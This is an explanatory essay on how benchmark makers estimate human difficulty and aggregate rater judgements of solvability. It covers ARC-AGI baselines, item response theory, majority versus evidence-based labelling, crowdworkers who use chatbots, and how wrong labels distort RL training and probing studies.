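The foundation deliberately made the 25 public games easier than the 110 hidden ones, and the two groups have few mechanics in common. It had come to believe that models could score well on hidden ARC puzzles by training on huge numbers of similar public ones. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. When the two sets are closely matched, a public score is informative, but training on the public set also does more to raise the hidden score.

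### How Humanity's First Exam established that its questions are easy

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) designed *Humanity's First Exam* to contain questions that almost anyone can answer but that AI models still sometimes get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of questions, each made up of a seed question and three close variants.

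Reviewers first had to judge each seed question simple to explain, easy to solve without special knowledge, and absurd for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to answer it incorrectly at least once in four tries.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that at least three of four independent raters answered each final seed question correctly, and that average accuracy was 90.8%. A question that meets this bar has a measured solve rate of either 75% or 100%. The average would be 90.8% if all four raters were right on 86 of the 136 seed questions and three were right on the other 50.

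Four raters are enough to rule out a question that most people fail, but too few to rule out one that a large minority fails. A question that only 60% of people can answer would pass the three-out-of-four rule nearly half the time.

The 90.8% is also lower than the scores of the five best models, which answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The comparison is loose because the models answered all 544 questions, while the human figure covers only the seeds. The exam's main measure is stricter and requires a model to answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of answering correctly each time would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since someone who can count the mugs once can usually do it again, but the raters' single attempts are not enough to estimate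 how much better.

### Why a low solve rate does not mean unsolvable

For *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Li, Kargupta and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific and had them think aloud while working on 30 problems that required no expertise. Of their 1,346 answers, 507 (38%) were correct. If a benchmark maker had counted each failed attempt as a vote for "unsolvable" and labelled problems by majority vote, they would have rejected many problems that some participants had solved.

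Some of the wrong answers may reflect the grading, since the problems included loosely defined ones, such as case analyses, where a grader has to decide what counts as correct. ARC puzzles don't require that judgment, so a 38% solve rate on case analyses is not equivalent to a 38% solve rate on ARC puzzles.

In the recordings, people heading for a wrong answer reasoned less coherently and commented more on their own thinking. The study counts remarks on whether the problem can be solved among these comments. A participant's doubt about a problem is therefore partly a sign that the participant is struggling, which is a reason not to treat it as independent evidence about the problem. Models' reasoning stayed coherent even when their answers were wrong, so it gave less indication of an error.

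*HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual questions, has a procedure for finding out why people fail. Three ordinary adults check each question. If they disagree, the benchmark's makers attribute the disagreement to ambiguous wording, several plausible answers, unclear evidence in the image, or human error. The makers revise questions with any of the first three faults, have new reviewers check them, and discard those that fail again. If they blame human error, they keep the question only after another independent reviewer confirms that it is sound. This makes it harder to keep a faulty question by blaming the people who checked it.

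### Turning a solve rate into a difficulty estimate

A plain solve rate depends on who tried the problem. If strong solvers attempt one problem and weak solvers attempt another, equal solve rates do not mean equal difficulty. Item response theory, which test designers developed for examinations, separates the two. Its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives the probability that a person solves a problem as

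P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the problem's difficulty, both on the same scale. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. It rises towards 100% as ability increases and falls towards 0% as difficulty increases.

Suppose ten people with an ability of 0 each attempt three problems. Rearranging the formula gives b = ln[(1 − p) / p], where p is the solve rate.

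| Solved by | Estimated difficulty b | Predicted chance for a person with θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | −1.39 | 92% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 of 10 | 1.39 | 40% |

Suppose that half of a group with ability 1 solve problem A, and half of a group with ability −1 solve problem B. The solve rates are equal, but A has a difficulty of 1 and B has a difficulty of −1. A person with an ability of 0 would have a 27% chance of solving A and a 73% chance of solving B.

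In practice, nobody knows solvers' abilities in advance, so a program estimates abilities and difficulties together from the full table of who solved what. This requires some overlap, with the same people attempting several problems. Chollet and colleagues measured difficulty by the plain solve rate. They assigned puzzles at random, which makes large differences in ability between the groups less likely, but with only about seven people per grid, some puzzles will still have gone to stronger solvers than others.

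The formula has no value of b for an unsolvable problem, because it implies that a sufficiently able person will almost certainly solve a problem of any finite difficulty. If nobody solves a problem, the best-fitting difficulty is infinite, whether the problem is impossible or merely too hard for the people who tried it. Statisticians can force a finite estimate by assuming that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the result then depends partly on that assumption. Researchers can therefore use item response theory to rank problems that somebody has solved, but not to determine whether the others have a solution.

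### What two to ten people can tell

Between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. If two out of ten people solve a puzzle, the 95% confidence interval for its true solve rate runs from 6% to 51%, which corresponds to a difficulty between about 0 and 2.8 on the scale above. If only two people attempt it and both solve it, the interval runs from 34% to 100%.

The number of testers also affects which problems are kept. The table gives the chance that at least two people solve a problem, assuming they work independently.

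| True solve rate | Kept if 2 people try it | Kept if 10 people try it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 20% | 4% | 62% |
| 50% | 25% | 99% |
| 80% | 64% | over 99% |

The "at least two solvers" rule is stricter for puzzles that fewer people tried. With two testers, it discards three-quarters of the puzzles that half of all people can solve, while with ten, it keeps most of the puzzles that only one person in five can solve. Two solvers are still sound evidence that a puzzle is solvable, even if eight other people failed.

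The average solve rate for a whole set is much more precise than the rate for a single puzzle. With 120 puzzles and seven attempts at each, the margin of error for the difference between two sets' averages is about four points. The ARC-AGI-2 sets, whose averages match to within one point, may therefore differ slightly more than that. Sets with equal averages can also differ in how difficulty is spread across their puzzles. A set in which every puzzle has a solve rate of 75% has the same average as one in which half the puzzles are at 50% and half at 100%, but a weak system might do much better on the second.

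*StateSight* (2026), a benchmark of spatial puzzles for models that can read images, had 30 adults complete the same 60 puzzles. It classes a puzzle as "human-easy" if at least 80% of them solved it and "human-hard" if fewer than 70% did. Leaving out the puzzles in between is sensible, but 30 people are too few to classify a borderline puzzle with confidence. A measured rate of 80% has a confidence interval from 63% to 91%, so some "easy" puzzles would probably change class if 30 new people took the test.

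### Does human difficulty predict model difficulty?

Within one kind of problem, the problems that people find harder are often harder for models too. Every model that Xue and colleagues tested did worse on *ReliableMath* problems whose flaws experts had rated harder to spot. The ARC puzzles follow the same pattern. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the average time for a person to solve a puzzle at about 30 seconds in the first version and 5 minutes in the second, although Chollet and colleagues measured 2.7 minutes for the second. OpenAI's o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. The designers of the second version also tried to block the search methods that had worked on the first, so human difficulty may not account for the whole drop.

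Human solve rates are much worse at predicting how high a model will score. In May 2025 no system in Chollet and colleagues' table scored above 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By February 2026 Land's system had reached 72.9%. The puzzles had not become easier for people, so no one could have used human solve rates to predict which of these scores to expect.

In ARC-AGI-3, how hard a game is for a model can depend greatly on the software around the model. On a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with a program from Duke University that helped it manage its history of moves. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the program. People had completed both games without help.

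The one-parameter formula assumes that problems have the same order of difficulty for every solver. The riddles that Fascendini and colleagues altered violate this assumption, because the altered versions were easier than the genuine ones for people but harder for models. No single set of difficulties can fit both groups, so a benchmark maker who estimates b from human answers cannot simply place models on the same scale.

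Humanity's First Exam includes only questions that people found easy and at least one model had failed, so it can't show how often such reversals happen. It is better evidence of the kinds of task where they occur. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text.

A different approach is to measure what a question demands instead of how many people solve it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, uses written rubrics to rate the demands that each question makes on abilities such as attention and verbal comprehension, and then predicts a model's success from the ratings. It also rates how untypical the question is, how much text it involves and how hard it is to guess. A human solve rate may not reflect how untypical a question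 is for a model at all, because the question may have appeared many times in the model's training data and still be new to every human participant.

### Testing people under comparable conditions

In 2025 Chollet and colleagues argued that the original ARC lacked a reliable human baseline to compare with models' scores. Outside studies had tested people on the public puzzles, but with different participants, incentives, time limits and screens, and nobody had tested a large group on the hidden puzzles under consistent conditions. Their solution was to have the benchmark's makers test people themselves, using the same protocol for everyone.

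Testing people and models under the same rules can still favour one of them. *StateSight* scored both by exact match and set no time limit, but it did not let people make scratch drawings. The ban probably lowered human solve rates on puzzles about rotating and arranging objects, whereas a model that writes out its working has something like a notepad.

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model on each level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's number and squaring the result, with a cap for unusually efficient play. The human number comes from the middle of the ranking of people who finished the level, such as the third-best of five. People who failed the level don't affect this number, and for a game that only just passed the selection rule, it may come from only two people.

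These scores are easy to mistake for solve rates. A model that needs five times as many actions as the human baseline earns 4% for that level, and the test normally stops it if it takes longer. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. With that score, the model could have completed up to an eighth of the levels, weighted by their place in the game, but very inefficiently. The human "100%" beside it means that at least two people finished each game, however many actions they took. Publishing how many people tried each game, how many finished it and how many were excluded would let readers compare human completion with model completion.

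## How separate judgements become a label, and what a wrong label does

ARC puzzles stayed in the benchmark if two people solved them, even if eight others failed. Benchmarks that ask people for their opinion on whether a problem is solvable usually count votes instead, so each vote for "unsolvable" cancels one for "solvable". A simple count doesn't account for the different kinds of evidence the two labels need.

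### One solution against many failures

A problem is solvable if at least one acceptable solution exists, so one working example proves it. Suppose two verifiers say that nobody can roll out dough without a rolling pin, and a third rolls it out with a wine bottle. The problem is solvable, although a majority vote would label it unsolvable.

A problem is unsolvable only if every possible approach fails. A general argument can prove this, as it does for 2x + 4y = 7 in whole numbers, and a program can prove it for a maze by searching the whole maze. Failed attempts don't prove it, because they cover only the approaches that people thought of.

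Failing to solve a problem is still evidence that it is unsolvable, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely each person was to find a solution if one existed. Suppose 78% of problems are solvable, about the share in *MacGyver*, and three people independently fail to solve one. If each had an 80% chance of finding an existing solution, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 3%. If the solution depends on a trick that only one person in ten sees, the chance is still 72%. The three people can't tell which case they are in, because anyone who knew about the trick would have used it.

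### Majority, unanimity or one valid solution

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 problems, of which 780 are solvable and 220 are not. Each rater calls 20% of the unsolvable problems solvable and 10% of the solvable ones unsolvable. Three raters judge each problem independently, and the majority decides. The majority wrongly rejects a solvable problem if at least two raters do, which has a probability of

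3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The majority wrongly labels about 22 of the 780 solvable problems "unsolvable". It recognises an unsolvable problem with a probability of 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896, so it correctly labels about 197 of the 220. The benchmark therefore has about 219 "unsolvable" labels, and 22 of them are wrong.

A perfect solver would be marked wrong for solving those 22 problems, so it would score about 90% on the "unsolvable" part of the benchmark, while a model that answered "unsolvable" to everything would score 100%. The errors don't show in the totals, because 219 is almost exactly the true number of unsolvable problems.

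The table compares this result with other rules, using the same raters.

| Rule | Labelled unsolvable | Of these, really solvable | Unsolvable problems labelled solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater decides | 254 | 78 | 44 |
| Majority of three | 219 | 22 | 23 |
| "Unsolvable" only if all three agree | 113 | 1 | 107 |
| "Solvable" if anyone gives a valid solution | 221 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring all three raters to agree on "unsolvable" makes solvable problems less likely to be mislabelled, but it lets one mistaken "solvable" vote override two correct "unsolvable" votes. A benchmark maker could require unanimity for both labels and discard every split vote. That would leave about three wrong labels but remove 316 of the 1,000 problems. Many of the discarded problems would be ones where functional fixedness misled one or two raters, which benchmarks like *MacGyver* are meant to include.

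The last row of the table is too optimistic because it assumes that everyone who correctly calls a problem solvable can write a working solution, and that checkers never accept a bad one. About 15% of the *MacGyver* participants' answers were partly or mostly wrong for reasons other than misjudging solvability. Many people who choose "solvable" therefore have no good solution. Suppose each rater finds a working solution to only 75% of the solvable problems, and checkers accept one bad solution in ten. The rule then produces about 23 wrong labels in total, compared with 45 for majority vote. Adding raters would produce more working solutions, but also more bad ones that checkers could accept.

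The best rule is therefore to let one person propose a solution and have several people check it. Tian and colleagues used this rule for the gold answers, requiring all three verifiers to accept a GPT-4 solution before it entered the benchmark. Their paper describes no rule for combining the three votes on solvability. One of its captions refers to problems "that humans think are unsolvable", which is more accurate than "unsolvable".

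The *MacGyver* verifiers were probably better than the raters in this example. If both error rates are halved, two raters disagree on 11.4% of problems, close to the 11.5% estimated for *MacGyver*. A majority would then get about 6 of 219 "unsolvable" labels wrong, equivalent to about 10 of the 377 in *MacGyver*. A perfect solver would score 97%. This estimate holds only if the verifiers made their mistakes independently.

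### Why the worst efficiency rating counted

Tian and colleagues graded most kinds of answer by majority vote, but they used the worst of the three ratings for solutions to solvable problems, because some graders did not know the best method and overrated clumsier ones.

The same asymmetry justifies this rule. A solution is efficient only if no shorter one exists, so a single grader who knows a shorter one can prove it inefficient, however many others have missed it. For solvability, the same reasoning favours the most optimistic rater, because the rater with a solution knows something the others don't.

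In both cases, the lone rater should have to give evidence for their judgement. Under the *MacGyver* rule, one careless click on "inefficient" lowers a good solution's grade. If the researchers had asked that rater for the shorter method, they could have checked the objection.

### Estimating each rater's errors

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater errs when nobody knows the correct answers. This method can be applied to solvability labels.

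1. For each problem, take the share of raters who chose "unsolvable" as a first guess at the probability that it is unsolvable.
2. Treat these guesses as correct, and estimate how often each rater misses an unsolvable problem and how often each rejects a solvable one. Also estimate the overall share of unsolvable problems, π.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability for each problem.
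4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

odds of "unsolvable" = π / (1 − π) × the product, over all raters, of P(vote if unsolvable) / P(vote if solvable)

In the example, the odds that a problem is unsolvable start at 220 / 780 = 0.28. Each "unsolvable" vote multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and each "solvable" vote multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22. Two votes for "unsolvable" and one for "solvable" give odds of about 4, or a probability of 80%. Three votes for "unsolvable" give a probability of 99.3%. Nearly all of the 22 wrong labels therefore come from split votes.

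If all the raters are equally good, as here, the method produces the same labels as a majority vote. The labels can differ when one rater is better. Suppose two ordinary raters vote "unsolvable", and a third, who misses only 5% of unsolvable problems and rejects only 2% of solvable ones, votes "solvable". The probability that the problem is unsolvable is then 48%, so the method labels it solvable.

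The method needs many judgements from each person. If the 160 workers in the *MacGyver* pool shared the verification equally, each judged about 32 of the final problems, of which only about seven were unsolvable. That is far too few to measure how often someone misses an unsolvable problem. The method also gives a vote the same weight whether or not the rater has a working solution, so benchmark makers should check any proposed solutions first and then apply the method to the problems that remain.

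### Keeping disagreement as data

Dawid and Skene's method assumes that each problem has one correct label and that disagreement comes from error. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that this is often false for crowdsourced labels, and that disagreement can reveal a vague question or a category with unclear boundaries. On this view, a benchmark should keep the individual votes instead of reducing them to one label.

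The argument is convincing for some solvability judgements but not for others. People can have different opinions about whether ironing pizza through foil is "safe and reasonable", and better raters might still disagree. But 3, 3, 8, 8 can make 24, so if two out of three people say it can't be done, they have missed the solution, and the split doesn't measure how solvable the problem is.

Storing each rater's vote and reason lets users distinguish these cases and exclude doubtful labels. In the example, all three raters chose "unsolvable" for 113 problems, and a perfect solver would score over 99% on them. A researcher could report that score separately from the score on the problems where raters disagreed, without discarding any problems.

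### When raters share a blind spot

All these calculations assume raters make their mistakes independently. Functional fixedness makes that unlikely, because most people have learned the same ordinary uses for objects.

Suppose 5% of the solvable problems need a trick that no rater sees, and raters make independent mistakes on the others. Each rater still rejects 10% of the solvable problems overall, but a majority of three now wrongly labels about 45 of them unsolvable, instead of 22. A perfect solver would score only 81% on the 242 problems labelled unsolvable. Adding raters would remove almost all the wrong labels caused by independent mistakes, but the 39 problems that need the trick would stay mislabelled.

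Agreement also rises, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 to 0.62, because raters who share a blind spot give the same wrong answer. A benchmark maker who chose the set with the higher kappa would get the worse labels. Dawid and Skene's method does not help either, since it would attribute the errors to a newcomer who saw the trick.

Tian and colleagues' results show how much shared errors can matter. They collected about four answers per problem from people and the same number from GPT-4, varying the wording of GPT-4's instructions to make its answers less repetitive. People's failures overlapped about as much as chance predicts, and all of their answers were wrong on only 1.2% of the problems. On average, 63.0% of GPT-4's answers were correct, so with independent errors all four would have been wrong on about 2% of the problems. All were wrong on 7.7%, or about 25 problems instead of the expected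 six.

Asking one model four times evidently provides less independent evidence than asking four people. Some of GPT-4's repeated failures may come from hard problems, but the people attempted the same problems and their failures hardly overlapped.

### Crowdworkers who use language models

Many crowdworkers now get their answers from language models, which matters when those answers are used as labels. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was an early attempt to measure this on Mechanical Turk, where workers had to summarise medical texts of about 400 words. The researchers used known examples of each to learn how to tell human summaries from generated ones. The Decoder's *AI text floods one of the most important human data sources* reports that between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries came from language models.

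Later evidence covers surveys too. In *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, Zulkey (2024) reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated responses in those conducted after 2022. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* describes a Max Planck Institute investigation in which nearly half of the respondents had copied and pasted their answers.

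The newest figures differ greatly between platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, accepting only US participants with an approval rate above 98%. Its checks flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. The samples are small, but chance cannot explain the gap, since the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 92% for Mechanical Turk.

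The study also found that 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, while none of the Prolific participants did. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers may have been coordinating, or one person may have been using several accounts. Votes from such accounts are not independent, whether or not a language model wrote them.

The 83.7% does not apply to the *MacGyver* verifiers, although they worked on Mechanical Turk. They did the task about three years earlier and had passed a qualification task, and choosing "yes" or "no" takes less effort than writing survey answers. Still, the 2023 summaries show that workers on the platform were already using language models around then. Tian and colleagues recruited their independent solvers through Prolific, where the recent figure is much lower.

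Suppose that 40% of the raters in the original example copy their verdict from the same chatbot, which gives everyone the same answer and is wrong as often as a person. In 35% of cases, at least two of the three raters have copied the chatbot, so its answer becomes the majority label.

| Raters who copy the chatbot | "Unsolvable" labels | Of these, wrong | Perfect solver's score on them |
|---|---|---|---|
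| None | 219 | 22 | 90% |
| 40% | 231 | 42 | 82% |
| 84% | 252 | 74 | 71% |

With 84% of raters copying the same chatbot, three votes are barely better than one. A biased chatbot would make the labels even worse. GPT-4 proposed solutions to 58.2% of the problems that *MacGyver* labels unsolvable, so workers who copied it would have labelled many of them solvable, and a model tested on those labels would get credit for agreeing with GPT-4.

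Existing studies mostly measure written answers, and workers may behave differently when they only choose a label. A trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) should provide more direct evidence. It plans to recruit about 3,000 US participants from Prolific, with comparison groups from other platforms, for tasks that include data labelling and reasoning about probability. The researchers will randomly vary the payment and ask participants about their use of AI.

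### Wrong labels in later tests

Other researchers rely on a public benchmark's labels without asking the raters again. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* uses the *MacGyver* labels to select 300 solvable problems. At the error rates in the original example, 23 of 781 "solvable" labels are wrong, so about nine of the 300 problems would have no solution. At the lower rates that fit *MacGyver* better, two or three would have no solution.

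Deshpande and colleagues trained models on the word game Codenames and used *MacGyver* only as a test, so errors in its labels could not affect training. But the model that graded the answers was given each problem's solvability label and told to give only 1 point out of 5 to any answer that contradicted it, so a wrong label could lower a perfect solution's score from 5 to 1. A grader without the label might have detected that the solution worked.

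Those four points matter because some of the measured improvements were tiny. The average feasibility score of the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 2.9327 to 2.9412 after training. Over 1,683 problems, that adds up to about 14 points, roughly the same as four answers moving from 1 to 5. Wrong labels affect the scores both before and after training, so their effects mostly cancel out. But they could still hide or create a difference this small if training changed how often the model's answers differed from them.

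### Wrong labels in training

A wrong label does more harm when it determines the reward in training. UnsolvableRL, a training method from Peng and colleagues, rewards models for recognising unsolvable problems.

| Response | Problem labelled solvable | Problem labelled unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the stored answer | +1 | No stored answer |
| Gives another answer | 0 | 0 |
| Says "unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |

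A model can also respond that a problem is beyond its capabilities. The reward for this response is positive if the model's recent success rate on the problem is below a target, and negative if it is above.

The penalty of 0.5 discourages guessing "unsolvable". Suppose a model estimates a probability q that a problem has no solution, and would certainly solve it otherwise. Saying "unsolvable" scores q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and giving an answer scores 1 − q, so "unsolvable" is the better choice only if q is above 60%.

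If someone labels a solvable problem unsolvable, a correct solution gets a reward of 0 and a false claim that the problem is unsolvable gets 1. The training algorithm then takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for all responses to the same problem, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose six of eight responses solve the problem and two call it unsolvable. The two wrong responses get a value of +1.73, and the six correct ones get −0.58. The algorithm therefore pushes the model towards the wrong answer, even though most of its responses were correct.

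The labels affect what models learn. Peng and colleagues trained one small model with the penalty but without unsolvable problems, and it recognised only 4.2% of the unsolvable problems in the test. With neither, it had recognised 68.8%. The full method raised a larger model's detection rate from 38.8% to 87.5% and its accuracy on solvable problems from 43.4% to 69.4%.

Few of Peng and colleagues' training labels are likely to be wrong. Programs confirmed the unsolvable puzzles, and only 32 of the 637 training problems are altered competition problems whose labels depend on a language model's judgement. People checked the altered problems in the test set but not these 32. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) relies more on models. Its researchers made training problems by removing information from existing mathematics problems, and used a separate language model to check whether each was solvable.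 If the checking model overlooks a solution, the model being trained learns to overlook it too.

### Wrong labels in studies of what models know

Two 2026 studies by the same team use the ReliableMath labels to examine what happens inside a model. They train probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) uses one probe to predict whether a problem is labelled unsolvable, and the researchers treat its output as the model's knowledge. Another probe predicts whether the model's response treats the problem as unsolvable, which they call verbalization.

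Xiros and colleagues measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Across seven models, the knowledge probe scored between 0.66 and 0.87, and the verbalization probe between 0.83 and 0.94. When models answered unsolvable problems instead of rejecting them, the verbalization signal changed more than the knowledge signal. The researchers interpret this as a gap between the models' knowledge and what they express.

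Wrong labels could explain part of the difference between the two probes, because only the knowledge probe depends on the ReliableMath labels. The verbalization probe uses labels from a language model, which agreed almost perfectly with two people on a sample of 100 responses. If ReliableMath's experts caught 80% of the bad problems, 6% of the remaining "unsolvable" problems would really be solvable, and a probe that detects true solvability perfectly would score about 0.97 against the labels. If the experts caught half, the share would be 25% and the score about 0.88. Wrong labels at these rates could not account for a knowledge score as low as 0.66.

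A wrong label can also make a correct answer look like a failure to admit what the model knows. One ReliableMath problem asks how many licence plates have two different letters followed by two different digits, if the two letters must be the same. It is labelled unsolvable, but "0" is a reasonable answer because no plate meets the conditions. The model in the printed example answered 1,170, which is wrong under any reading, but the study would also have counted "0" as inventing an answer to an unsolvable problem.

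The probe may also have learned something other than solvability. DeepSeek-R1 rewrote every problem labelled unsolvable, while the solvable ones keep their original wording. The probe could partly rely on signs of rewriting, which would also appear in a rewritten problem that still has an answer. The probe would then indicate that the model "knows" the problem is unsolvable even though the model has correctly solved it.

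Xiros and colleagues also changed the models' internal numbers to make them reject more problems. One model did reject more unsolvable problems, but without a safeguard its rejection rate on solvable ones also rose, from 1% to between 60% and 80% at the highest settings. The safeguard applied the change only when the knowledge probe classified a problem as unsolvable, so a probe trained on wrong labels could cause the change to be applied to the wrong problems.

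*More Capable, Less Faithful* extends this work to French and Greek by translating the ReliableMath problems. The translations keep the original labels, so any wrong label in the English set carries over to the other two languages. In this study, a model is faithful when its response agrees with the probe's prediction. Qwen3-30B solved the most problems in English, but it was faithful slightly less often in English (71.2%) than in French (73.0%) or Greek (72.3%).

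Comparing languages removes some, but not all, of the effect of wrong labels, because every language has the same ones. Suppose a problem labelled unsolvable has an answer, and the probe predicts "unsolvable" in every language. A model that finds the answer in English but gives up in Greek would count as unfaithful in English and faithful in Greek. This could make models look less faithful in the language they reason in best, the pattern the study reports for Qwen3-30B. Having people recheck the problems where results differ between languages would show how much of the gap comes from wrong labels.
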